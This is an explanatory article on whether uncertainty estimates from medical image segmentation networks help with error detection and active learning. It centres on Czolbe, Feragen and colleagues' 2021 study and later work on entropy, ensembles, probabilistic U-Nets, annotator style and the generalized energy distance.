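# Aasa Feragen on whether segmentation uncertainty is useful in medical imaging

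## What segmentation uncertainty is and how models produce it

Segmentation is marking which pixels of an image belong to an object, such as a tumour on a CT scan or a lesion in a photograph of skin. The result is a mask, an image of the same size that labels each pixel as object or background. Drawing masks by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers train neural networks on masks that annotators, usually clinicians, have drawn, then use the networks to segment new images.

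Such a network traditionally returns one mask per image, with a sharp outline whether or not the image supports one. But scans contain noise, some lesions fade gradually into healthy tissue, and experts who look at the same scan draw different boundaries. Czolbe, Arnavaz and colleagues (2021), in *Is segmentation uncertainty useful?*, warn that a single mask can therefore give "a false impression of certainty". Many methods now add an estimate of uncertainty, often as a heat map laid over the image. The 2021 paper asks what these estimates represent and whether they help with two jobs: finding errors in a mask, and active learning, which means letting the model choose the images that people should annotate next. (They helped with the first and not with the second.)

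Aasa Feragen, the last of the paper's four authors, is a professor at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) who came to medical imaging from pure mathematics, with a 2010 doctorate in topology from Helsinki, according to DTU Compute's *Inaugural lecture Aasa Feragen* (2023). Feragen's work focuses on uncertainty quantification, explainable AI and algorithmic fairness in healthcare, according to *Aasa Feragen*, a biography on the site of the research project TrustMind. One of Feragen's grants, described in the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Responsibly Uncertain*, funds research on how a model's uncertainty relates to failures of the tools meant to explain the model or make it fair.

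### From an image to a probability for each pixel

All four models in the 2021 study build on the U-Net, a network that Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox designed for biomedical images (*U-Net*, 2015). Its first half shrinks the image in steps, so that each position summarises a larger region. The second half restores the resolution, and direct connections between the halves carry fine detail across. *A Review of Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Probabilistic Image Segmentation* (Valiuddin, van Sloun and colleagues, 2025) describes the U-Net as still the usual choice in medical work.

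At its last layer the network produces one score per class for every pixel. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

Here $a_k$ is the score of class $k$. If a pixel scores 1.1 for lesion and 0 for background, then $e^{1.1}$ is about 3 and $e^0$ is 1, so the probability of lesion is about 3/4. To get a mask, the software applies a threshold, typically 0.5, and labels every pixel above it as lesion. Pixels at 0.51 and 0.99 then get the same label. Uncertainty estimates use the probabilities from before the threshold.

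Training ties these probabilities to the annotations. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, penalises the network more heavily the less probability it gave to the annotator's label. If annotators call half of all pixels of a certain appearance lesion and the other half background, the network gets its lowest average penalty by outputting 0.5 for them. In principle, even an ordinary U-Net can therefore learn how often annotators would mark a pixel. Whether it has done so is a matter of calibration, the agreement between predicted probability and actual frequency. Of the pixels to which a calibrated model gives an 80% probability of being lesion, 80% are lesion. Valiuddin and colleagues caution that the softmax values of modern networks are rarely well calibrated without correction.

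### Pixel-wise entropy

The 2021 study measures how undecided a model is about a pixel by the entropy of its probabilities. With two classes and a lesion probability of $p$, the formula is

$$H(p) = p \log_2 \frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2 \frac{1}{1-p}$$

and the unit is the bit. At $p = 0.5$ both terms equal 0.5, and the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum. At 0.75 the terms are 0.31 and 0.5, which gives 0.81 bits. At 0.9 they are 0.14 and 0.33, or 0.47 bits in all. The curve is flat near the middle and steep near the ends, so a pixel at 0.75 still counts as highly uncertain. It is also symmetrical: a probability of 0.1 has the same entropy as 0.9, because the measure ignores which class is ahead.

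Entropy is calculated from the model's output alone, without comparing it to the true segmentation. A network that gives a probability of 0.99 to the wrong class has an entropy of only 0.08 bits at that pixel. Czolbe and colleagues show a very certain but incorrect segmentation, which they attribute to model bias. They write the network's output as the true segmentation plus a bias plus an error. People tend to interpret uncertainty as a guide to the error, which Czolbe and colleagues consider realistic mainly when the bias is small.

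### Uncertainty from the data and uncertainty from the model

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, as most of this literature does. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. In segmentation, its sources include blurred boundaries and disagreement among experts, and collecting more images of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training data would reduce it. A blurred boundary in an image may call for another scan or a second opinion, while a gap in the training data is a reason to distrust the model on that image altogether.

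A single probability of 0.5 is compatible with either. Telling them apart takes several plausible models, and a formula from information theory that Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, lay out and then criticise:

total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average prediction. The expected entropy, which is the average of the models' individual entropies, serves as the aleatoric part. Subtracting it from the total gives the mutual information, which serves as the epistemic part. The mutual information measures how much one would expect to learn about the pixel's label by finding out which model is right.

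If two models both output 0.5 for a pixel, their average is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the expected entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is 0. All of the uncertainty is aleatoric, because both models give the pixel the same even odds. If one model instead outputs 0.01 and the other 0.99, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but each model's own entropy is only 0.08 bits. The remaining 0.92 bits are epistemic, because each output is close to certain but the two point to opposite labels.

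In their 2021 study, Czolbe and colleagues computed only the total. When a model could produce several samples, they averaged 16 and took the entropy of the average, so both pixels would have the same shade on the study's heat maps.

Splitting total uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts also has problems. Wimmer and colleagues accept the formula's mathematics but dispute how people interpret it. In one of their cases, a learner knows nothing about a pixel, so every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. One would expect epistemic uncertainty to be highest here, but the formula gives about 0.28 bits, far below the 0.92 bits for the two confident models that contradict each other. The aleatoric part is also suspect because it is an average over models that may all be wrong, and the result doesn't show how much their errors have distorted it.

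Experiments on medical images gave similar but less stark results. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) trained 19 combinations of methods on lung CT, MRI of throat tumours and photographs of the retina. In every combination with an explicit epistemic component, that component averaged less than a fifth of the aleatoric one, even on images unlike the training data. Total entropy was therefore nearly the same as aleatoric entropy. Still, for most models and tasks, the component that theory recommends outperformed the alternative, so the split carried some information.

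### What varies in each of the four models

Sampling a segmentation model means running it again on the same image to get another segmentation. The 2021 study compared four models that differ in what changes between runs.

A plain U-Net with softmax output has fixed weights, so the same image always yields the same probabilities. With only one model to average over, total and expected entropy are equal, so the mutual information is zero however unfamiliar the image is. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates the danger with a point far from the training data that a softmax classifier assigns to one class with probability 1. Sampling each pixel independently from the U-Net's probabilities would produce varied masks, but they would be speckled. Czolbe and colleagues instead applied a threshold to the probabilities, which gives one coherent mask.

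The second model is an ensemble of four U-Nets with identical architecture. Each network predicts one mask, so the ensemble can offer at most four different masks. The method goes back to *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), which proposed training several networks and using the spread of their predictions to measure uncertainty. In the 2021 study, the lung scans came with four annotations each, and every network learned from its own set of labels, so differences between the networks partly reflect differences between radiologists. The skin images had one annotation each, so all four networks learned from the same data and differed only in their random starting weights and the randomness of training. Zepf, Frellsen and Feragen (2024), in *Navigating Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, later classified ensembles of annotators as an aleatoric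 method and ordinary deep ensembles as an epistemic one. Ensembles take more computation to train, since each member needs its own training run, but ensembles of five ordinary softmax networks ranked best overall in the comparison by Christensen and colleagues.

Monte Carlo dropout produces varied predictions from a single network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step to keep the network from fitting its training data too closely. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, pass the same image through the network many times with different units missing, and average the results. They prove that this approximates Bayesian inference, which averages over all the weight settings that are plausible given the data. Because the effective weights vary between passes, the uncertainty counts as epistemic. In the 2021 study, the dropout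 layers switched off half of their units on average.

The probabilistic U-Net keeps its weights fixed and varies an extra input. Kohl, Romera-Paredes and colleagues introduced it in *A Probabilistic U-Net for Segmentation of Ambiguous Images* (2018). The extra input is a latent variable, a short list of numbers that encodes one way of segmenting the image. Both they and the 2021 study used six numbers. A side network takes the image and outputs a mean and a variance for each number. The model draws six values from those distributions and attaches them to the U-Net's last feature map at every pixel, and a few small layers then produce a mask. Another draw gives another mask, and only those last layers need to run again. During training, a second side network takes the image together with one annotator's mask and estimates which six values would reproduce that mask. The loss pulls the output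 of the first side network, which receives only the image, towards that of the second.

Because one draw governs the whole image, the pixels of a sampled mask are consistent with each other. This matters when experts disagree about whether a lesion is present. If two radiologists outline it and two leave the scan blank, a plain U-Net can at best output 0.5 throughout the region. That matches how the radiologists split at each pixel, but it doesn't show that each of them either outlined the whole lesion or marked nothing. A well-trained probabilistic U-Net would return the full outline in about half of its samples and an empty mask in the rest. Kohl and colleagues argue that complete alternatives are also more useful later on, because a clinician with other information can pick one, or order a test that would decide between them.

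The latent variable is meant to capture variation among annotators, so its uncertainty is aleatoric. But if the samples are treated as separate models, the entropy formula counts their disagreement as mutual information, the supposedly epistemic part. An earlier benchmark, ValUES, swapped the two labels to address this. Christensen and colleagues found no clear pattern to justify even the swapped version, and they advise against using the formula on models without an explicit epistemic component.

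### Unambiguous and ambiguous tasks

How much these methods matter depends on the task. Czolbe and colleagues call a task unambiguous when annotators agree on one true outline. Their example is ISIC18, a collection of skin lesion photographs with clearly visible boundaries. In an ambiguous task, no true outline is accessible, because the image lacks the information or because experts differ in judgement. The model should then reproduce the whole distribution of masks that experts might draw, rather than recover one correct mask.

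Their ambiguous example is LIDC-IDRI, a set of 1,018 lung CT scans. Four radiologists from a pool of twelve marked lesions on each scan, and each could revise their marks after seeing the others' anonymised annotations. They still disagreed often. In image patches where at least one radiologist had marked a lesion, half of the annotations on average were blank.

The paper qualifies its distinction by warning that a dataset with one annotation per image, such as ISIC18, will look unambiguous even if the underlying task is ambiguous. If three dermatologists would have drawn three different outlines but the dataset holds only one, a model cannot learn from their disagreement. Using several annotators does not help if each image goes to only one of them, because a difference between annotators then looks like a difference between images. None of the four models can detect when annotator disagreement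 is missing from the data.

Even several annotations per image do not guarantee that a model will reproduce the variation between annotators. Zepf and colleagues examined prostate scans that six annotators had each outlined. The outlines barely differed, and they attributed the remaining variation to slips in locating and drawing the edge. A plain U-Net's entropy matched that of the annotators about as well as any specialised method's did, while the probabilistic U-Net and an ensemble of annotators tended to add variation that was absent from the annotations. The test set held only seven images, so the ranking of methods is tentative. They advise looking at how annotators differ before choosing a model, because a plain softmax may be enough for small, unsystematic drawing errors but not where experts disagree about what is there.

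## Finding errors and choosing images to annotate

Czolbe and colleagues presented their results at the Information Processing in Medical Imaging conference in June 2021. They tested both error detection and active learning on the ISIC18 skin images and the LIDC-IDRI lung scans. They used 1,500 skin images for training and 547 each for validation and testing. They took slices with a lesion from the lung scans and cropped them to 128 by 128 pixels. They divided the lung data by patient, with 722 patients for training and 144 each for validation and testing, so that no patient's scans appeared in more than one group.

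### Is entropy higher where the mask is wrong?

For the error test, Czolbe and colleagues sorted pixels into four groups: lesion the model marked correctly, background it wrongly marked as lesion, lesion it missed, and background it correctly left unmarked. They then compared the groups' entropy, which on both datasets was lower where the models were right than where they were wrong. The correlation between entropy and error was significant at the 1% level for all four models.

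The choice of model made little difference. The plain U-Net, which needs one training run and one pass per image, was competitive with the other three. Monte Carlo dropout and the probabilistic U-Net produce more varied masks, but they take more computation to train and have extra settings to tune. The results give little reason to take on that extra work for someone who only wants to know which parts of a mask to check. The paper cites Jungo and Reyes, who reached a similar view in 2019 for unambiguous tasks.

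A significant correlation is a fairly weak result, though, because it doesn't show what share of the errors a given entropy threshold would catch, or how many correct pixels it would also flag. Two of the study's results suggest that it could flag many correct pixels. On the skin images, the dropout model had high uncertainty even where it was correct, which Czolbe and colleagues think may be due to bad calibration. On the lung scans, all four models had high entropy on lesion pixels that they had marked correctly. A radiologist looking at such a heat map would see most of the lesion shaded, whether or not the outline was right.

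Czolbe and colleagues suggest that the lung result arises because lesions take up few pixels and annotators often disagree about them. When they tried a loss function that gave the rarer class more weight, the models became more certain about correctly marked lesions, but their overall segmentation error rose. Most of a lung crop is easy background, so much of the correlation there may come from the contrast between that background and everything else.

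The lung test also left out every pixel on which the radiologists disagreed. That was reasonable, because "error" has no clear meaning where there is no agreed answer. But it removed many of the pixels where a user would most want a warning. (Model entropy does tend to be high on disputed pixels, as the next section discusses.)

The most serious limit is that entropy can miss confident errors, such as the very certain but incorrect mask that the paper attributes to model bias. For example, a model may have learned to leave out the pale rim of a certain kind of lesion. Averaging several samples doesn't help if they all share the bias, because averaging only reveals where they differ. Low entropy is therefore poor evidence that a mask is correct, although high entropy is a decent reason to look again.

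### Ten rounds of active learning

Active learning puts the same numbers to a different use. If annotators can afford to outline only a few hundred images, it might pay to spend their time on the images that the model finds hardest. Czolbe and colleagues simulated this with images whose annotations they already had but initially withheld:

1. Pick 50 images at random, reveal their annotations and train a model on them for 5,000 update steps.
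2. Run the model on the remaining images and compute the entropy of every pixel.
3. Add up the entropies within each image to get one score per image.
4. Reveal the annotations of the 25 images with the highest scores, add them to the training set and train again.

They repeated the cycle ten times, which increased the training set from 50 to 300 images. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with 25 randomly chosen images in each round. They used the probabilistic U-Net only on the lung data, because it is meant for tasks with several annotations per image.

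Random choice reduced the test loss faster on both datasets. On the project's web page, Czolbe and colleagues write slightly more cautiously that it did better "in most cases". In the paper, they don't state how many runs each learning curve is based on or report a significance test. This matters because a curve depends partly on which 50 images it starts with. The claim that random choice is better is therefore less secure than the paper's other conclusion, that choosing by uncertainty brought no advantage for a fixed number of annotated images.

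### Large lesions and disputed lesions

One of the paper's explanations is that the summed score favours images with a large foreground, meaning many lesion pixels. A lung crop has 16,384 pixels. Suppose that background pixels have an entropy of 0.01 bits each, and compare two crops:

- Crop A has a lesion of 900 pixels at 0.7 bits each. The lesion contributes 630 bits and the background about 155, which makes 785.
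- Crop B has a lesion of 100 pixels at 1 bit each, the maximum. The lesion contributes 100 bits and the background about 163, which makes 263.

The procedure picks A, although the model is more uncertain about each lesion pixel in B. Dividing by the number of pixels doesn't change the choice, because both crops are the same size. Czolbe and colleagues explain that all the models were uncertain about lung lesions, so the procedure kept adding images with large lesions, which skewed the proportion of lesion to background in the training set.

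They also point out that summing the pixel entropies is strictly correct only for the softmax model. The sum equals the entropy of the whole mask only if the pixels vary independently, and in the other models they vary together. For example, if a probabilistic U-Net either outlines a 400-pixel lesion in full or leaves it blank, with equal probability, the mask's entropy is 1 bit, but the sum is 400 bits because it counts the same bit once for each pixel.

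The other explanation is that when annotators disagree about an image, their masks contradict each other and the model learns little from them. Czolbe and colleagues often found that the radiologists had disagreed on images chosen for their uncertainty. Active learning usually assumes that an annotator supplies the right answer, but these images didn't have one.

This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The authors found these cases by looking at images that had caused a large increase in test error, and they show one example without saying how many there were. This explanation also can't directly account for the skin result, because each skin image had only one annotation and so no recorded conflict. The paper's observation about large foregrounds also concerns the lung data. Why random choice did better on the skin images remains largely unexplained.

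### One score for a whole image

Later work supports the first explanation. In *ValUES*, a framework for testing uncertainty methods, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) say the 2021 study's summed score might favour larger objects. They found that summed uncertainty correlated with object size in images with a single object, and they dropped the sum for their own lung experiments.

One replacement slides a small window over the image and keeps the highest total found in any window. With a window of 10 by 10 pixels, crop A above would score 70 and crop B, if its lesion is a square, would score 100, which reverses their order. Another replacement averages only the pixels above a threshold. This would also rank B first, with a score of 1 bit to A's 0.7.

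This wasn't enough to make active learning clearly worthwhile. Kahl and colleagues trained models on one type of image, such as benign lung nodules, then used them to choose images to annotate from a pool that included another type, such as malignant nodules. The gains over random choice were marginal for malignant nodules and for street scenes. The size bias was probably a real fault in the 2021 experiment, but removing it doesn't guarantee a useful method.

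Error detection has the same problem when someone must decide which masks to send back to a clinician. Kahl and colleagues argue that this decision concerns whole images, so testing individual pixels, as the 2021 study did, leaves out the step from pixels to images. *ValUES* is not the only paper to find that this step matters. According to *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024), average confidence is biased for images with a large foreground, and a comparison on brain tumours found that more sophisticated scores detected failures better.

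Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026), in *Better than Average*, compared such scores on ten datasets, including lung nodules and tissue slides. The usual choice, the plain average, was suboptimal because it can give the same score to faint uncertainty across the whole image and intense uncertainty in a small patch. The alternatives have faults too. For example, a thresholded average includes only pixels above a set value, such as 0.5. If a single pixel at 0.9 is above that threshold, the score is 0.9. If a second pixel then rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the score drops to 0.75, even though the image's uncertainty has grown.

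No single score did best everywhere. Guarino and colleagues got more consistent results by combining several, including some that measure how concentrated the uncertainty is in clusters or along edges. So the 2021 finding that entropy points to errors holds up reasonably well, but which scores to use to turn a heat map into a reliable warning of errors depends on the dataset.

### A harder random baseline

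Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025) ran the largest check on the active-learning result, training more than 7,500 networks for *nnActive*. They used four sets of 3D scans: heart structures (ACDC), fifteen abdominal organs (AMOS), kidneys with tumours and cysts (KiTS), and the hippocampus, a part of the brain. They tested three annotation budgets on each set and averaged every experiment over four random seeds, which addresses the doubt about single runs. Annotating a whole 3D scan is very slow, so they used the methods to select small blocks, scoring each block by its average uncertainty.

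All five uncertainty methods beat plain random sampling, each by a significant margin in more than 37% of the comparisons. Plain random sampling was a weaker baseline here than in 2021, which probably explains some of the apparent contradiction with that year's result. Most of a 3D scan is background, so a random block often contains nothing worth outlining, whereas the 2021 lung crops all came from slices with a lesion, so a random choice almost always contained something to outline. The networks and training also differed.

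Lüth and colleagues therefore added a fairer baseline. It places a third of its blocks at random and aims the rest at structures from randomly chosen classes of interest. In practice a person would have to find those structures, but the researchers argue that roughly locating an organ is quick compared with outlining it. No uncertainty method was reliably better than this foreground-aware sampling. Only predictive entropy, the measure used in the 2021 study, won slightly more often than it lost.

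The results varied a lot between datasets. The measure was the Dice score, which is twice the overlap of two masks divided by their combined sizes, on a scale from 0 to 100. On the abdominal scans with the smallest budget, predictive entropy ended at 39, plain random sampling at 36 and foreground-aware sampling at 71. Entropy sampling repeatedly selected similar blocks and underrepresented small organs such as the adrenal glands. On the kidney scans the uncertainty methods did better, because networks trained with foreground-aware sampling had too few examples of the varied background, and they marked structures that weren't there.

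Each method selected the same number of blocks for annotation, but the blocks chosen by entropy contained more foreground and so probably took longer to outline. Lüth and colleagues conclude that an improved random strategy may be enough in many practical cases.

### Balancing the classes and adding noise

Two months later the same group published a method that did beat the harder baseline. *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (Lüth, Traub and colleagues, 2026) presents ClaSP PE, short for class-stratified scheduled power predictive entropy, which makes two changes to selection by entropy.

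The first is a separate ranking for each class of structure:

$$u_c(x) = p_c(x) \cdot u(x)$$

Here $u(x)$ is the entropy at a point in the scan, $p_c(x)$ is the predicted probability of class $c$ there, and $u_c(x)$ is the resulting score. If a point has probabilities of 0.6 for liver, 0.3 for tumour and 0.1 for background, its entropy is about 1.3 bits, its liver score is 0.78 and its tumour score is 0.39. The method compares tumour scores only with each other, so a large liver can't keep small tumours from being chosen. It fills 66% of each round's budget with equal numbers of blocks per class and chooses the rest by ordinary entropy.

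The second change is to add random noise to the logarithm of each block's score. Without it, the top of the ranking may consist of near-duplicates. The noise has scale $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ rises from 1 in the first round to 100 in the last. At a scale of 1, the noise can easily double or halve a score, so early choices are partly random. By the last round, the scale is 0.01 and the noise changes scores by about 1%, so the ranking is almost purely by uncertainty. This schedule is meant to explore while the model is still poor and concentrate on hard cases once its uncertainty is more informative.

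Lüth and colleagues tested this in 24 settings: the four *nnActive* datasets, three budgets and two block sizes. ClaSP PE had the best average final Dice score, 72.8 against about 62 for plain random sampling, and was the only uncertainty method to beat foreground-aware sampling on average. It still did significantly worse than foreground-aware sampling in roughly a fifth of the comparisons, nearly all on the abdominal scans with small budgets. Spread over fifteen organs, 200 blocks come to fewer than 14 per organ. Training for longer reduced these shortfalls but didn't remove them.

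Because the group had developed the method on those four datasets, they then applied it to four others without adjusting it. The final Dice scores were:

| Selection method | Liver and liver tumours (LiTS) | Abdominal organs (WORD) | Teeth and jaw (ToothFairy2) | Breast tumours (MAMA-MIA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random | 52.4 | 78.0 | 64.3 | 58.2 |
| Foreground-aware random | 50.1 | 78.3 | 68.6 | 45.1 |
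| Predictive entropy | 65.4 | 79.0 | 72.0 | 64.7 |
| ClaSP PE | 65.8 | 78.4 | 71.5 | 68.6 |
| All training data annotated | 77.3 | 80.7 | 72.6 | 71.0 |

Neither random strategy significantly beat ClaSP PE in any comparison on these four datasets. ClaSP PE's gains over random selection are large for liver and breast tumours and negligible for abdominal organs. Ordinary predictive entropy also scored higher than both random strategies on all four datasets, and slightly higher than ClaSP PE on two. So the new parts of ClaSP PE seem to matter less for the final score here than on the original benchmark, except on the breast scans. The general conclusion that uncertainty doesn't help in choosing images no longer holds, at least for 3D scans annotated block by block.

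### Conflicting annotations remain untested

ClaSP PE fixes some of the problems from the 2021 paper. It scores blocks of a fixed size, which limits the advantage of large objects, and its class quotas stop one large structure from taking most of the annotation budget. Its noise addresses near-duplicates, a problem the 2021 paper didn't discuss. Too much foreground can still do harm, as Czolbe and colleagues suspected. On the breast scans, foreground-aware sampling did much worse than plain random sampling.

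Neither *nnActive* nor the ClaSP PE study tests the other cause, disagreement between experts. Both train and score their networks against a single reference mask per scan, so no selected block can have contradictory outlines. If experts did disagree about a region, its entropy would be high and ClaSP PE would tend to select it, as the 2021 procedure did.

In theory, mutual information avoids this problem because it leaves out the uncertainty that all the plausible models share. BALD, one of the methods in *nnActive*, ranks blocks by mutual information and did worse overall than predictive entropy. But each scan had only one mask, so the comparison was unlikely to show this benefit.

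Kahl and colleagues came closer to a direct test, using 901 lung nodules that four radiologists had each outlined. Measures of epistemic uncertainty were generally better than total uncertainty for choosing images, but not for the malignant nodules. Since all four radiologists had outlined every nodule, the data lacked the strongest kind of disagreement in the 2021 study, where some experts marked a lesion and others left the image blank. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would repeat the same selection on the same images, once with the conflicting masks and once with an agreed one.

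## Annotator disagreement and unfamiliar images

On the lung scans, entropy followed both the disagreement among radiologists and the models' own errors. Czolbe and colleagues grouped pixels by how the four radiologists had labelled them. The models' median entropy was below 0.1 bits where all four agreed and above 0.7 where they disagreed. The correlation was significant at the 1% level for every model, even the plain U-Net, which has no component for representing several opinions.

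Model entropy differed only slightly between three-to-one and two-to-two splits among the radiologists. This is roughly what a good model should produce, because the radiologists' votes have an entropy of 0.81 bits when they split three to one and 1 bit when they split evenly. The low median entropy where the radiologists agreed is less impressive, since it mostly reflects easy background. Entropy was also high on correctly marked lesions, so a dark patch on the heat map can be either a region experts would dispute or a lesion they all agree on.

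### Comparing sets of masks

Pixel-wise entropy can't show whether experts disagree about a lesion's edge or about its existence. To test whether the models could reproduce the radiologists' actual masks, Czolbe and colleagues used the generalized energy distance (GED):

$$D^2_{\text{GED}} = 2\,\bar d_{\text{between}} - \bar d_{\text{annotators}} - \bar d_{\text{model}}$$

Here $\bar d_{\text{between}}$ is the average distance between an annotator's mask and a mask sampled from the model, $\bar d_{\text{annotators}}$ is the average distance between two annotators' masks, and $\bar d_{\text{model}}$ is the average distance between two of the model's samples. The distance between two masks is 1 minus their intersection over union (IoU), which is the area of their overlap divided by the area they cover together. It is 0 for identical masks and 1 for masks that don't overlap. By convention, two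 blank masks have a distance of 0.

Even a perfect model can't make $\bar d_{\text{between}}$ zero if the annotators disagree, so the formula subtracts the other two averages. If the model draws from exactly the same distribution as the annotators, all three averages are equal and the GED is 0. The average distance between two samples from the model also measures, by itself, how varied the model's masks are.

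The probabilistic U-Net came closest to the radiologists' distribution of masks, with Monte Carlo dropout and the ensemble close behind. These differences were significant at the 1% level. The plain U-Net always returns the same mask, so it couldn't reproduce that distribution. The choice of model therefore matters for capturing disagreement, although it made little difference to finding errors. But varied samples aren't evidence that experts disagree, because the models also produced varied masks on the skin images, where they had learned from only one annotation per image.

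Monteiro, Pawlowski and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Segmentation Networks*, had proposed another way to sample coherent masks. Their network outputs a normal distribution over the whole map of pixel scores, including a covariance matrix that describes which scores rise and fall together. For a 128 by 128 image with two classes, the full matrix would have over a billion entries. The network outputs a compressed version instead:

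$$\Sigma = PP^T + D$$

In the lung experiments, $P$ had ten columns, and $D$ is zero except on its diagonal, so about 360,000 numbers are enough. The user can then generate as many masks as they want from a single pass through the network.

Monteiro and colleagues showed why the correlations matter with a toy problem, a line of 21 pixels with two equally likely labellings. The middle seven pixels were either all on or all off. Without correlations, the model learned that each middle pixel was uncertain, but its samples were speckled because it drew each pixel independently. Its log-likelihood was −4.87, about the same as for seven separate coin tosses (−4.85). With correlations it reached −0.93, much closer to the best possible value of −0.69, which corresponds to a single coin toss.

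On the lung scans, the stochastic segmentation network had a GED of 0.225, compared with 0.252 for the probabilistic U-Net and 0.607 for a plain U-Net. PHiSeg, another model with latent variables, did equally well at 0.224. The stochastic segmentation network's masks still varied more than the radiologists' did, with an average distance of 0.61 between two of the network's masks and 0.40 between two radiologists' masks.

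### Disagreement that comes from tools and habits

A low GED is useful only if the annotators' differences are worth reproducing. Zepf and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on choosing uncertainty methods, write an annotation as

$$A = f(C, b, \varepsilon)$$

where $C$ is the true outline, $b$ is a systematic tendency of the annotator and $\varepsilon$ is random drawing error. The tendency $b$ may reflect a real difference of opinion about an ambiguous image, but it may also come from the annotator's skill, tools or instructions.

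Some of the disagreement in the lung data has little to do with whether a lesion exists. Monteiro and colleagues point out that researchers cut the 3D scans into 2D slices. If one radiologist's outline of a nodule ends a slice earlier than another's, the first radiologist's mask for the next slice is blank, even though both saw the nodule. The data also don't record which of the twelve radiologists drew which mask. The four sets of labels therefore don't come from four people with consistent habits, which makes it harder to separate habit from opinion.

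In *That Label's Got Style*, Zepf, Petersen and colleagues (2023) studied label style, the systematic differences in how people and software draw masks. They used skin images from the ISIC archive, each with three masks. Some masks were tight outlines from an algorithm that fills a region outwards from a starting point under an expert's supervision. Others came from a fully automatic algorithm whose results experts had checked, and the rest were polygons that specialists had traced by hand, often quite loosely. A standard model treats all of these masks as opinions about where the lesion ends, and one trained on the mixture drew lesions too large compared with the tight outlines.

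Their solution is to give the model the style of each mask as an input. A standard model learns $p(a \mid x)$, the distribution of annotations $a$ for an image $x$. The modified model learns $p(a \mid x, l)$, where $l$ is the label style. In the probabilistic U-Net, the side network that proposes latent values and the one that takes the annotator's mask during training both receive the style as extra channels alongside the image. At test time the user chooses a style, such as tight outlines. The model can therefore learn where lesions are from loose polygons and still produce tight outlines.

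The results for the probabilistic U-Net, measured against the tight outlines, were:

| Training | Mean excess area in pixels (standard deviation) | IoU | GED |
|---|---|---|---|
| All masks, style ignored | 6,019 (13,648) | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Tight masks only | 4,879 (15,106) | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| All masks, style given | 311 (8,332) | 0.77 | 0.57 |

The images have 65,536 pixels, so the average excess fell from about 9% of the image to 0.5%. Discarding the looser masks helped much less, probably because it left only 62 masks for training. Giving the style to a stochastic segmentation network also reduced its excess, from 5,176 pixels to 3,199, though training it on tight masks alone reduced the excess slightly more, to 3,142. The style-aware probabilistic U-Net had higher entropy at wrongly labelled pixels than the standard versions, which makes its heat map a better guide to errors.

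The average of 311 pixels had a standard deviation of 8,332, so many masks were still thousands of pixels too large or too small, and these errors mostly cancelled out. The skin data had only 300 image-mask pairs, with 22 tight outlines in the test set. There is good evidence that conditioning on style reduced a bias and improved the average mask, but little that it improved the distribution of masks, because GED barely changed. Zepf and colleagues acknowledge that they could check that distribution only cursorily. On a larger set of 3,906 pairs showing single cells, the excess fell from 370 pixels to 43, and GED again barely changed.

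*IMA++* (Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh, 2025), one of the larger collections now available, has 17,684 masks of skin lesions, with records of the tool and the reviewer's skill level. At least two masks exist for 2,394 of the images. *Segmentation Style Discovery* (2024) presents StyleSeg, a method that attempts to infer annotators' styles from the masks when nobody has recorded them.

Tools don't explain all of the disagreement, however. In *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?* (2025), Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh found that masks made with the same tool tended to agree more, but also that annotators agreed less about malignant lesions. The average Dice score between two masks was 75.3 for malignant lesions and 79.1 for benign ones. The gap was small next to standard deviations of more than 20 points, but it was statistically significant. Training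 networks to predict annotator agreement along with the diagnosis raised their balanced accuracy at diagnosis by an average of 4.2%, so treating all disagreement as a matter of style would discard information that helps with diagnosis.

Other datasets have hardly any systematic disagreement to model. For the prostate scans described earlier, Zepf and colleagues set $b$ to zero, which makes the average of the six outlines a good estimate of the true outline. A plain U-Net already estimates that average. The stochastic segmentation network did no better, although it has more parameters and needs computationally intensive sampling during training.

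### How blank masks distort the score

The 2024 paper also identifies a flaw in GED. A blank mask has an IoU of 0 with any mask that isn't blank, so the distance between them is always 1, however small the lesion. Disagreement about a lesion's edge usually produces a much smaller distance. In a dataset with many blank masks, GED therefore mainly measures whether the model draws a lesion as often as the annotators do.

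Suppose that half of the annotators outline a lesion identically and the other half draw nothing. Two annotators chosen at random then have an average distance of 0.5. Compare two models:

- Model A always draws the correct outline. Its average distance from the annotators is 0.5, and its samples never differ. Its GED is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.
- Model B is blank half of the time and otherwise draws a mask that has an IoU of 0.7 with the correct outline. A quarter of its comparisons with annotators pair two blanks, at a distance of 0. Half pair a blank with a mask, at a distance of 1, and a quarter pair two masks, at a distance of 0.3. The average is 0.575, and its GED is 2 × 0.575 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.15.

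B scores better on GED even though A has the better outline. Even if B's mask missed the lesion entirely, its GED would only rise to 0.5, the same as A's. B does reproduce the fact that half of the experts see no lesion, but a single score doesn't show what the user gives up in exchange.

Zepf and colleagues propose reporting two further measures. For detection, they keep the GED formula but set the distance between two masks to 0 if both are blank or both contain something, and to 1 otherwise. For the boundary, they calculate the ordinary GED after removing all blank masks. Model A scores 0.5 on detection and 0 on the boundary, while model B scores 0 and 0.6.

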